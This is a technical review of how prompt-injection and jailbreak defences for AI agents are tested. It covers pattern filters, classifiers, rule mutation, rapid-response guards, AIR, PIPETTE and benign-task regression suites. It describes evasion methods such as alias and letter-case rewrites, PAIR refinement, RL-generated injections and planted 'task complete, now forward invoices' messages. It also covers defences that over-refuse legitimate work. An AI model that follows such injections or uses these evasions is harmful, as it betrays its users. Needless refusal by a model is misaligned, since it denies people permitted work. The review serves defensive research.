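The June documentation gives more useful figures from about 65,000 harmless samples. ATR flagged about 9% of them in its default mode, which uses all active rules. It flagged about 0.24% in a stricter mode for automatic blocking, which uses only stable rules and adds a second check before they fire. The project intends the default mode for advice and evaluation, and the benchmark figures come from that mode. Quoting 97.2% recall beside 0.24% false positives therefore combines two configurations, and the stricter one catches fewer attacks.

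A test with few benign samples can miss an error rate of this size. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, hosts Agent Memory Guard, which checks everything an agent reads from or writes to its stored memory. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports a benchmark in which the guard caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of 15 benign samples. By the calculation used for clean replay results, zero errors in 15 trials gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. A guard that wrongly flagged 9% of harmless text would have about a 24% chance of flagging none of 15 independent benign samples.

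People designed the guard's detectors, and a coding assistant drafted some of the regular expressions, which the developers checked against the documentation of the companies that issue access tokens. Although the rules are not learned from attacks, two of the three misses look like overfitting. The patterns matched only tokens of an exact length, so the guard missed one token that was one character too long and another that was three characters too long.

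Vaishnavi Gudur, who created the guard, chose fixed lengths to avoid flagging random strings, and accepted that the patterns would stop matching when providers lengthened their tokens. If no provider issues tokens of the longer length, the strings the guard missed would not give access to anything. The third miss was a block of data just under the size limit. A separate check for sudden growth might have caught it in normal use, but the benchmark started every test with an empty history.

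### When the model has to catch what the filter misses

Narrow patterns would matter less if the model behind them refused the attacks they missed. Safety training, often called alignment, is meant to produce such refusals. Maiorano (2026), in *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, tested whether it does so in a chat service, not a tool-using agent.

Maiorano's earlier work compared versions of the service with different layers of defence. L0 had none and echoed each request. L1 added a filter of nine regular expressions, L2 had usage limits instead, and L3 combined the filter and limits with further checks. L4 placed the filter and limits in front of a live model, Gemini-2.5-flash. For the new study, Maiorano built L5, which is L4 without the filter, and compared it with L0 without rerunning the other versions.

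Of the 45 attack prompts, seven came from the earlier work. Another 25 used disguises such as encoding, split words or synonyms, and matched none of the nine patterns. The last 13 expressed a harmful aim in ordinary language, without technical disguise. Gemini wrote five paraphrases of each prompt. It also refined the 25 disguised prompts over five rounds with PAIR, a method in which an attacking model revises a prompt after reading the target's reply. The replies came from L0, which never refuses, so the attacking model had no refusals to work around. With five repetitions, the study produced about 1,555 results.

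The main measure was a program that searched each reply for fixed refusal phrases. By this measure, Gemini blocked 0% of the attacks in all five threat categories, the same as no defence. A language model that judged replies to the PAIR variants found that Gemini had blocked 56% to 100% of these variants, depending on the category.

The program searched for refusals by matching patterns, and Maiorano concludes that it missed refusals in less familiar wording. Replay tests check security rules for the same weakness. However, the program scored the originals and paraphrases, while the judge scored the PAIR variants, so some of the gap may come from differences between the attacks. Gemini also wrote the variants, answered them and judged the answers. Applying both measures to the same replies, with a judge from another model family, would largely resolve these problems.

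The error bars on the 0% are also too narrow. The study puts the upper limit below 5% in every category, but the 90 results in the smallest category come from paraphrases and repetitions of only three prompts. If all the results from one prompt tended to agree, the evidence would be closer to three independent trials, with an upper limit of about 63%.

The study cannot show how often rewording defeats the filter. Maiorano selected the 38 new prompts because they matched none of the filter's patterns, so it was bound to score zero on them. A replay test would start with attacks that the filter caught and then change them.

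### The same weakness in a trained classifier

A language model can also come to depend on surface details. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, examined Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model with extra training on security material. The model labeled scripts in PowerShell, a command language for Windows and other systems, as malicious or benign. Fetterman compared it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but not the security training.

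On 74 pairs of malicious and benign scripts that shared suspicious commands, Foundation-Sec labelled every script correctly and Llama scored 95.3%. A team that looked only at these results would choose Foundation-Sec.

Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the classifier had labelled correctly, without changing what the scripts did. Each rewrite had to pass a syntax check or manual review, and further checks confirmed that it kept details such as web addresses and file paths.

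| Class of rewrite | Variants | Foundation-Sec misses | Llama misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct substitution, such as a command's short alias | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Commands that the script assembles as it runs | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Changes of letter case | 63 | 9 | 0 |

Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153 variants, or about 12%. An attacker who knew which rewrites work could succeed more often than that, because 16 of the misses came from four groups of four variants in which every variant got through. Because the groups are so small, Fetterman treats them as priorities for further testing, not as estimates of how often real attacks would get through.

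Llama's clean record may also be due to its greater tendency to call scripts malicious. Its lower score on the original pairs came from flagging benign scripts. A classifier with that tendency will miss fewer disguised attacks, even if it is no better at telling them from benign scripts. Fetterman rewrote only malicious scripts, so the benchmark does not measure how many rewritten benign scripts Llama would also have flagged. Applying the same rewrites to benign scripts would help separate robustness from this tendency.

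Fetterman also changed the prompt to tell Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose. The model then detected all four scripts that had evaded it by using a command's short alias, but its misses on 43 variants with changed letter case rose from 5 to 12. Any fix therefore needs retesting with all the operators, including those the earlier version handled well.

A separate test, run before Fetterman tried any rewrites, partly predicted the misses. It replaced a telltale command in the model's internal representation with a neutral average, then measured how the model's confidence changed. For one download command, this made Llama less confident that the scripts were malicious but made Foundation-Sec more confident. The alias for that command later evaded Foundation-Sec in all four trials. The test didn't identify the other command family behind most of the remaining misses, so it can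 help testers choose where to start but can't replace testing with the variants.

### Pattern rules as one layer

Developers of pattern-based tools generally present them as one layer of a larger defence. Gudur calls the memory guard's detectors "a first layer". ATR's documentation recommends combining its rules with protected credentials, isolated execution and human approval for high-risk actions.

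Speed is one reason to run pattern checks first. The memory guard takes a median of 59 microseconds per check. The ATR plugin for ADK, a toolkit for building agents, needs neither a model call nor a network connection. *MCP-Guard* (2025), a defence for agents' connections to outside tools, runs its pattern detectors before any slower stage and stops there if they find a serious threat. Patterns are also much easier to inspect than a model's judgement, because an engineer can see exactly which text caused a match.

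A second layer helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If a filter and a model each miss 30% of attacks, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, but 30% do when they miss the same attacks. Testers therefore have to replay variants against the layers together as well as separately.

Normalising the input before matching can help pattern rules catch some disguised variants. Normalisation converts the input to a standard form, for example by decoding it, joining split words or replacing look-alike characters. Help Net Security notes that such disguises can defeat the memory guard's data-leak patterns if the guard does not normalise its input, but does not measure how many variants normalisation would help catch.

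Fetterman's results suggest that the choice of standard form matters. Foundation-Sec missed all four variants that spelled one command in alternating capitals, but only one of four in lower case. Converting the command to lower case first would probably have let the model catch most of them. But under the prompt about overall purpose, the model missed all four lower-case versions too. Restoring the spelling used in the classifier's training data might work better. Paraphrases are harder to handle because a new pretext has no standard wording to restore.

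Some rules avoid the problem by checking something the attacker cannot disguise. For instance, the memory guard blocks changes to protected entries based on where those entries are stored, so even an attacker who has read the rule cannot get past it by rewording the new content.

### Mutating the rule instead of the attack

Another approach is to write rules for likely attack variants before attackers use those variants. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes ARMS, a system that does this for Sigma rules, which search computer logs for signs of an attack. The rules cover conventional networks, but the method could in principle apply to agents.

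ARMS starts by identifying the attack technique behind an existing rule. It then looks for techniques that an attacker might use instead:

- techniques in the same branch of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods
- techniques with similar descriptions
- techniques that need the same conditions and serve the same tactical aim

A language model removes techniques that do not apply to the organisation's systems. For each remaining technique, ARMS finds an example command in Atomic Red Team, a library of scripted test attacks. Another model call then rewrites the original rule to detect that command.

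ARMS produced between 168 and 179 new rules from 50 public ones, depending on the model. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues asked a security practitioner and a language model to judge whether each new rule kept the original intent and suited the new technique. The judges accepted between 88.8% and 95.9% of the rules. An ordinary ChatGPT baseline produced 93 rules. The judges accepted 54.8% of these, and another 34.4% were unchanged copies of the original.

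In the other, more mechanical checks, between 95.5% and 100% of the ARMS rules converted into working search queries. The researchers also ran simulated attacks on a Windows machine and searched its logs. Between 49 and 55 of the new rules applied to that setup, and at least 94.1% of those detected the attack.

That detection rate would be stronger evidence if it came from attacks that weren't used to write the rules. ARMS writes each rule from a particular command, so detecting the same command again would be much like an ATR rule passing its own positive test. A stronger test would use a different implementation of the same technique.

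None of these checks measure false alarms on ordinary activity. The filter for the organisation's systems raised the share of relevant rules from 70.2% to 97.0%, but a relevant rule can still fire on an administrator's routine work. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues recommend that engineers initially review uncertain mutations before deployment.

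## Learning from one example or from thousands: Rapid Response, AIR and PIPETTE

The number of attacks a defence has learned from is a poor predictor of how many it will stop. In a 2024 experiment, a guard that had seen one example each of up to six jailbreak strategies blocked most new attacks using those strategies. In 2026, attackers hijacked an agent trained on 7,132 working prompt injections more often than a similar agent trained on 4,282. Both results are hard to interpret without knowing how the test attacks differed from the training attacks.

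### One jailbreak and a thousand imitations

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears, because no defence had withstood every jailbreak. It studies chat models, where the attacker is the user and the defence can simply refuse. An agent facing a prompt injection has a harder job because it still has to finish the user's task.

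Their method depends on a step they call proliferation. They gave a language model one observed jailbreak and a different harmful goal. The model summarised the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a new prompt applying it to the new goal. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. "One example" therefore meant one per strategy, and the model expanded these examples into between 5,000 and 6,000 attacks.

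Many of the imitations were poor. One had lost its harmful goal and was just a question about how to make an emergency signal for the neighbourhood from household items. The training sets were about as large as the total number of attempts, so Peng and colleagues evidently kept most of these failures. A harmless request labelled as an attack could teach a guard to refuse similar requests, which is a reason to check generated variants before using them for either learning or testing.

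Peng and colleagues tried five ways of using the enlarged set. One produced pattern rules. A language model wrote a regular expression for each attack and had up to five tries to make it match the attack without matching any known harmless prompt. Another method produced short reminders to add to the user's request. The other three fine-tuned the guard (a small language model that screens requests), gave the guard the five most similar attacks alongside each request, and trained a simple classifier on numerical representations of the text.

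### How far the lesson carried

The training attacks and the two test sets used separate groups of 100 harmful requests. The test set that Peng and colleagues call in-distribution kept each strategy in its original form, while the out-of-distribution set changed the form. For example, a strategy that had hidden the request in a table or a computer script now hid it in an unfinished paragraph, and one that had used a simple cipher or number codes now used Morse code.

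The defences had already seen an example of every strategy in the "out-of-distribution" test, so its changes were like those that mutation operators make in a replay test. The term can therefore suggest more than the test measured. Neither set held out a whole attack family.

With one example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the average ASR by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on the original forms and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on the changed ones. It was still very effective on the changed forms, but the share of the initial ASR that remained was about 16 times as large. The regular expressions also cut ASR more than 15-fold on the original forms, but lost much more of that reduction when the form changed.

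Proliferation with 1,000 attempts per strategy cut the fine-tuned guard's average ASR across both test sets from 12% to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues kept the training sets the same size by repeating examples when they had fewer variants, so the improvement came from the variety of attacks and not simply from more training. Proliferation helped the regular expressions less, cutting their ASR by about half.

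Using a more capable model to write the imitations had a smaller and less regular effect. Moving from the weakest to the strongest model reduced the fine-tuned guard's ASR by about 40%, while the other defences gained little.

### What happened to harmless requests

Peng and colleagues measured benign refusals on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT, after excluding inappropriate content. All five defences refused more of these requests than the original system. The fine-tuned guard had the smallest increase, and Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable.

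The experiment's design partly explains that small increase. After fine-tuning, the researchers adjusted the guard's threshold so that its refusal rate on the training data matched the original rate. The harmless training prompts also came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may have become better suited to WildChat, so its refusal rate might rise more on requests from elsewhere.

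Filtering probably also removed many of the harmless requests that most resemble attacks. A security student's question about why a published jailbreak works would be a useful near-miss test, as would a novelist's request for a scene about identity theft. Ordinary chat requests contain too few such cases to show how well the guard handles them.

Like SED, rapid response learns only from attacks that have succeeded, so Peng and colleagues recommend it mainly where a single failure does little damage. They also warn that attackers who know the method might design attacks around it, but they did not test this.

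Later systems made this kind of updating continuous and drew on a wider range of attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) argues for guards that keep learning after deployment. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard in commercial use that went through six rounds of updates. Each round began when the guard's operators confirmed a new form of jailbreak or a harmful category that the guard did not cover.

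Other systems try to learn about attacks before meeting them in use. *DARWIN* (2026) trains its guard against an attacking system that keeps developing new jailbreaks. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content on nine benchmarks, but this figure does not include mistaken refusals. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published research on jailbreaks and summarises each attack strategy it finds. Both methods reduce the need for a first victim to reveal an attack, although a summary of a published attack still needs testing to check that it describes the technique correctly.

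### From an incident to a guardrail rule

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) applied the idea of learning from one failure to agents that use tools. The system responds to an incident and then writes a policy rule to prevent it from happening again. An incident doesn't have to involve an attacker. In the paper's tests, a coding agent followed risky instructions, a simulated household robot poured coffee on a television, and a browser agent opened a phishing email.

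AIR uses separate rules for detecting incidents and preventing them. In the main experiment, people wrote the incident rules by hand. The agent then wrote the preventive rules, called guardrail rules, from what had happened. The process has four steps:

1. Trigger: each incident rule names a tool, and using that tool activates the rule.
2. Check: after the tool call, the agent compares a plain-language description of the incident with the state of its environment, the latest result and its recent history.
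3. Remediation: if the description fits, the agent follows the rule's instructions to stop the harm and restore a safe state. It then abandons the original task.
4. Rule-writing: the agent uses its plan, the tool call, the resulting state and the original check to write a guardrail rule. AIR applies the new rule to later plans and blocks a matching action before the tool runs.

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to organise a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. It then deletes the copy under the incident rule, which covers copies of sensitive files. Finally, the agent writes a guardrail rule that covers plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

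The new rule drops the word "sensitive". Xiao and colleagues point out that it still lets the agent copy ordinary project files, but read literally, it would block the agent from copying a harmless template out of a system directory. A benign task that requires such a copy would show whether the model applies the rule literally or makes an exception.

### What AIR's eradication rate measures

Xiao and colleagues counted an incident as eradicated if the new guardrail rule prevented "the same incident in future runs". They judged each case by hand and don't describe using reworded or different tasks for this measure. In their summary, they report a success rate above 95% for all three agents. The totals across the individual risk categories are as follows.

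| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Eradicated | Share of all incidents eradicated | Eradicated as a share of detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 567 | 542 | 535 | 94.4% | 98.7% |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 | 138 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Browser agent | 47 | 44 | 43 | 91.5% | 97.7% |

The eradication rate is above 95% for all three agents only when counting just the incidents that AIR detected. In one category for the coding agent, Xiao and colleagues report 25 eradicated incidents but only 19 detected ones, which is odd because AIR writes its rule after detecting an incident. Without that category, the coding agent's rate among detected incidents is 510 of 523, or 97.5%.

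These figures are good evidence that an agent can turn a detected incident into a rule that prevents the same incident. They don't show whether the rule would stop a variant, because AIR could score just as well with rules tied closely to the original tasks.

A second experiment comes closer to testing this. Xiao and colleagues ran random samples of tasks three times, letting AIR add or revise guardrail rules as it went. The first round began with no guardrail rules.

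| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrail rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser agent | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine of the rules were enough to prevent all 54 of the coding agent's original incidents, so at least some rules covered several tasks each. However, the later rounds reused the tasks AIR had learned from. Xiao and colleagues present the experiment as a test of protection across tasks, but it doesn't separate training variants from test variants, so it doesn't show how the rules handle new ones.

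AIR included benign tasks for the household robot and the browser agent, but not for the coding agent. The robot tests paired hazards with safe actions that looked similar, such as heating a potato instead of a fork in a microwave. The system reported no incidents in 50 safe robot tasks, of which the robot completed 45. It also reported none in 35 safe browser tasks, but the browser agent completed only eight of these, so many runs may have ended before reaching an action that could cause a false alarm.

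More importantly, these tests counted false incident reports. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether AIR had loaded its newly written guardrail rules, which block plans before an incident can occur. The results therefore support the hand-written incident rules but do not show that the learned guardrail rules allow legitimate work. Rerunning the paired microwave tasks with the learned rules active would test this directly.

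When Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write the incident rules as well, some were too specific and others too abstract. For example, a rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave could miss other dangerous objects, while a general warning that microwaves can cause fires could lead to false alarms. With these rules, AIR eradicated about 90% of the incidents it detected.

### A larger collection and a weaker agent

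In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that learning from thousands of successful attacks can avoid overfitting better than learning from one incident, but that this depends on what the collection contains. They retrained agents on attacks instead of writing rules, but anyone who writes rules from a large set of attacks faces the same problem.

They compared two tools that use reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, to generate prompt injections. In each, an attacking model writes an injection and earns a reward if the target agent carries out the planted instruction. One tool is RL-Hammer. *PISmith* (2026) introduced the other to test defences that block almost every attack early in the attacking model's training.

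PISmith and RL-Hammer attacked the same 560 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the combinations and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

He and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each collection, using two methods. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for completing the user's task without obeying the injection. Supervised fine-tuning taught the agent to imitate actions it had taken when no attack was present.

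They tested each trained agent on 40 combinations from AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. They used one fixed attack that imitates chat formatting and two adaptive attacks that could revise an injection about 250 times. The table gives the result for whichever attack succeeded most often. It also shows how many of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

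| Agent and training method | Hijacked after RL-Hammer training, of 40 | Hijacked after PISmith training, of 40 | Clean tasks after RL-Hammer training, of 97 | Clean tasks after PISmith training, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 53 | 59 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 48 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 29 | 25 |
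| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 15 | 16 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the less secure agent in three of four settings, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 11 and 19 is uncertain, because a 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 39 percentage points if the samples were independent. A paired analysis of the 40 combinations could narrow that interval.

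The 40 combinations include only 17 different attacker goals, and all ten combinations from the Slack part of the benchmark share one goal. He and colleagues chose the 40 combinations because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. This selection makes the test demanding, but it also means that the hijack rates are not estimates for the whole benchmark.

Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 60 of the 97 clean tasks and Llama completed 39. In the comparison with the largest security gap, the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed six fewer clean tasks than the one trained on PISmith's. Some of the RL-Hammer-trained agent's resistance may have come from acting less, since security training is known to sometimes make agents abandon tasks.

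The experiment does show that a large number of successful attacks does not guarantee good training data. He and colleagues suspect that both tools found a few effective techniques and kept reusing them. They do not claim that this fully explains the results, since the collections also differed in other ways.

### Different words, same technique

Both attack tools had features meant to encourage variety. RL-Hammer can reward an injection for sharing few word sequences with others or for having a different embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). PISmith rewards less predictable word choices but reduces that reward once its attacks start succeeding.

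An attacking model can satisfy these checks without finding a new technique. He and colleagues report that RL-Hammer's developers found their model changing letter case, rewording its injections or adding irrelevant text at the start. These changes are easier ways to earn a reward for variety than finding a new way to mislead an agent.

One planted message might say that an agent has finished sorting invoices and should now forward them to an outside address. Another might say that the agent has finished arranging a meeting and should now share a list of clients. The messages differ in topic, action and wording, but both falsely claim that the user's task is complete. Details such as names, addresses and account numbers can place their embeddings far apart. An agent that learned to recognise this false claim might still be vulnerable to an instruction disguised as an entry in its own task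 list.

This helps reconcile the results with *Rapid Response*, where more variants made the guard much stronger. Peng and colleagues tested the guard on strategies it had already seen, so learning from more variants of those strategies helped. More variants of one technique help much less against a different technique.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already reported the diversity of attack styles separately from the overall diversity of attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* recommends that buyers of security products ask how many distinct techniques a test covered, because a count of successful attacks mostly measures how active the testers were.

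### Measuring and rewarding new techniques

To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues first remove the details of the task. A language model reads each successful injection and explains in general terms how it diverts the agent. Another model turns each explanation into an embedding. PIPETTE, their system, then looks for a small set of basic techniques whose combinations can approximate all these explanations. It does so by minimising:

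½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X contains the embedded explanations, D contains 32 basic techniques, and Γ contains the weights for combining them. The first term measures how badly the combinations reproduce the explanations. The second term is a penalty on large weights, and α controls its strength. Because of this penalty, PIPETTE tends to use only a few techniques for each attack.

For a new injection, PIPETTE finds the basic techniques that best match its explanation. A language model then rates how fully these techniques account for the attack, and PIPETTE converts the rating to an Explainability Score (ES) between 0 and 1. A rewording of a familiar trick should score close to 1, and a new technique close to 0.

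During attack generation, PIPETTE adds a reward for novelty:

novelty reward = S × (1 − ES)

S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. Multiplying by S stops the attacking model from earning this reward with strange text that has no effect on the agent. PIPETTE rebuilds its set of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the earlier records, so the attacking model cannot earn the full reward repeatedly for the same discovery.

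The same score can measure how well a collection covers attacks from elsewhere. He and colleagues applied it to the injections that imitate chat formatting, which none of the tools had used for training. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving after its first two measurements, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. Because PIPETTE trains with this score, a higher score is weaker evidence than an improvement in security would be. He and colleagues also have not compared the language model's ratings with human judgements.

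Security did improve after training on PIPETTE's collection. The worst attack hijacked Qwen3-4B on 8 of the 40 combinations with reinforcement learning and on 1 with supervised fine-tuning, and Llama on 4 and 2, respectively. All four results were better than with either of the other collections.

PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B. Size alone therefore did not make PISmith's collection less useful. To isolate the effect of variety, He and colleagues would need to train agents on equal-sized samples from the three collections and compare the agents on the same tasks.

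The full system also changes how the agent learns. Before each action, the agent checks whether retrieved text contains an attempt to redirect it and whether its planned tool calls serve the user's request. It can use information from retrieved text for that request but cannot adopt a new goal on the text's authority, much like Rule C in the invoice example. Further feedback on each word or word fragment favours output that is more likely when the agent ignores the injection than when it follows it.

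With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 63 clean tasks, up from 60, and Llama completed 40, up from 39. These gains are too small to show that security training improved the agents' general ability, but neither model had the large losses seen in the earlier comparison.

Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both agents. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often, reaching 10% against the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B. The same attack had reached 92.5% before the full training. He and colleagues limited these attackers to about 250 attempts and gave them a small model to write the injections. PIPETTE also collected its attacks from the original agents and did not repeat the process after training, so the collection could not cover weaknesses that the training introduced.

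## How a benign-task regression test is built

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update to detect the virus W32/Wecorl.a. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the update also matched svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run. McAfee's software quarantined the file, and many of the computers crashed or restarted repeatedly. The Independent, citing a local news site, reported that the fault hit 8,000 of the 25,000 computers in the University of Michigan's health system and medical school.

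McAfee said the update had "passed our quality testing", according to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*. But the company acknowledged in a notice to corporate customers, quoted in Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010), that the tests had left out Windows XP Service Pack 3 running VirusScan Enterprise 8.7, a McAfee product for businesses. AFP's *McAfee* (2010) reported that an executive blamed a recent change to the test environment.

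Jason (2010), in *Follow-up*, gives a fuller, second-hand account of the cause, based on what a McAfee engineer told a meeting of affected IT staff. The engineer said a colleague had changed the test environment to match that of a government defence customer, and nobody had restored it. The engineer also said the new definition was so general that it matched svchost.exe as well as the virus. The virus attacks system programs, according to McAfee's description in IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, so healthy system files were the obvious thing to test.

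Even a test on the right version of Windows would have missed the fault if it used default settings. eWeek reported that the update did no harm where companies had left one process-scanning feature switched off, which was the default.

A benign-task suite for an agent has the same limitation, because it covers only the tools, settings and tasks it contains. McAfee later planned a laboratory that would test updates on copies of customers' standard installations. A company that runs an agent can similarly build its suite from the tools, skills and instructions its agent uses.

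### Running each task with and without the rule

A regression is a task that the agent completes without the rule and fails with it. To find regressions, testers keep the model, prompt and tools the same and change only the rule:

1. Give the agent a fresh copy of the mailbox, files and memory, and run the task without the rule.
2. Restore the same starting state, add the rule and run the task again.
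3. Repeat both steps several times, alternating between the two conditions so that a change in an outside service affects both equally.
4. Check the final state with program code, and record whether the agent refused, whether the rule fired and on which tool call.

Repeated runs separate the rule's effect from the agent's ordinary unreliability. If an agent completes a task in 8 of 10 runs without the rule, a drop to 7 with the rule could easily be chance, but a drop to 0 is almost certainly due to the rule.

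Testers can also create false regressions if they keep only the tasks that passed a single run without the rule, because some of those passed by luck. As with the validity check on attack variants, the remedy is to do new runs of the chosen tasks, both with and without the rule.

A log of when a rule fired helps explain a failure only if the rule has a clear moment of firing. A policy rule sits in the agent's instructions and can change its behaviour without visibly blocking anything. Even material the model doesn't need can have this kind of effect when it is in the input. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites evidence that making an unnecessary tool available can worsen answers to questions the model could answer without it. For policy rules, comparing completed work therefore matters more than checking the log.

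Counting refusals alone also misses some failures. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) used GPT-4o to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer alternatives without doing what the user asked. The researchers compared GPT-4o with a judge from another model family on 270 replies. This sorting catches polite evasions, but only a check of the final state also catches other failures, such as producing a malformed tool call, repeating the same step until time runs out, or reporting work that the agent hasn't done.

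A security rule can make a task take more work for the agent or the user without causing it to fail. An agent whose rule blocks one tool may find another route that takes twice as many steps, or it may ask the user to confirm every action. Recording steps and confirmations along with completed tasks reveals this extra work.

### Three sets of tasks

A suite needs ordinary tasks, near-miss benign tasks, and user tasks that the agent performs while an attack is present.

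Ordinary tasks should resemble the agent's real workload, preferably in the same proportions, so that the results estimate how much of a typical user's work the rule will break. Near-miss tasks overrepresent cases where an over-broad rule is likely to do damage, so the failure rate on them doesn't reflect typical use. The two sets therefore need separate scores. If a rule breaks 20 of 50 near-misses and none of 950 ordinary tasks, the pooled failure rate is 2%, which hides a serious fault in one kind of work.

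In a task under attack, the user might ask for a summary of the morning's mail when one message contains a planted instruction to forward invoices. The agent should complete the summary and forward no invoices. A rule that ends the session as soon as it detects the instruction would prevent the theft, but it would also let anyone who can send an email stop the agent from working.

### How researchers build near-misses

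Researchers first built near-miss sets for chat models. *XSTest* (2023) uses safe requests that look like unsafe ones, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. One version of Llama 2 called that question "not meaningful" and didn't answer it. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to lexical overfitting, an oversensitivity to particular words and phrases. A learned security rule that is triggered by an attacker's vocabulary fails in a similar way.

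*OR-Bench* (2024) generates safe prompts automatically by having a language model rewrite harmful ones. Asking for a single rewrite was inefficient because the result could still be harmful. For example, a question about killing a person might become one about murdering someone. When the model wrote several versions at once, they varied in how harmful they were. Some stayed close to the original, such as a question about killing a character in a video game, while others moved further away, such as a request for help making a prop knife for a play. The method produced 80,000 prompts, and the researchers tested 32 models on them.

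A third set, NotInject, targets guards that screen text for prompt injections. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built it by comparing how often words appear in attacks and in ordinary requests. They ranked the words in each collection by frequency and calculated:

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

Here R_b(w) is a word's frequency rank in ordinary requests and R_m(w) is its frequency rank in attacks. If "ignore" were the 2,000th most common word in ordinary requests and the 20th in attacks, the difference would be 1,980, making "ignore" a strong candidate for a trigger word. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words from the list.

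Li and Liu used another model call to turn the remaining words into harmless sentences, which they checked by model and by hand. The set has 339 sentences: 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. In 2024, the four open-source guards they tested wrongly flagged at least 40% of the sentences.

Newer guards do much better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the worst affected guard, Granite, flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from none to four and WildGuard from one to three, changes small enough to be chance. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none of the 339 sentences, so the 95% upper bound on each guard's error rate for sentences of this kind is about 0.9%. A guard that never flagged anything would also score perfectly, so these results mean little without the matching results on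 attacks.

A trigger word in an isolated sentence is also an easier test than the same word in the middle of a task. *CAPTURE* (2025) places NotInject's trigger words in the context of a particular application, with an instruction that fits that application. Its benign samples cover six domains, with 339 for training and 171 for validation and testing.

A learned rule's own conditions are a better source of near-misses than a general word list. Testers can take each condition and look for legitimate work that meets it. In the invoice case, the company's security team might send staff a warning that quotes the planted message, and a user might ask the agent to summarize the warning. That task is benign even though the quoted text is hostile. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* applies the same distinction by counting any refusal to translate, rephrase or otherwise process sensitive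 text as over-refusal if the task is harmless.

That example would test a policy rule or a text filter, but not a pattern rule that checks forwarding calls, because a summary involves no forwarding. A near-miss for the pattern rule has to produce a similar tool call, such as sending an invoice to the company's accountant. Some systems use benign examples to write their rules, and those examples cannot also be used to test them.

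### Agents that failed before any attack arrived

A defence can score well on single prompts and still ruin an agent's work. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) studied models trained to resist prompt injection. Their defence is in their parameters instead of a written rule, but the test design and its problems also apply to written rules.

Li and Zhao tested three defences. StruQ uses markers to separate instructions from outside data and trains the model on 50,000 pairs of benign and attack examples. SecAlign trains the model to prefer safe replies over ones that carry out a planted instruction. Meta's version, Meta SecAlign, adds a separate label for untrusted data. The base models were Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

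Each agent attempted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with up to ten steps per task. If the agent refused or produced an invalid action, the harness prompted it to try again. Li and Zhao added attack-like phrases to tool results with 30% probability. These phrases could not affect the first step, because the agent had not yet received a tool result.

| Agent | Valid first action | Refused at first step | Invalid first action | Ran out of steps |
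|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 13.4% |
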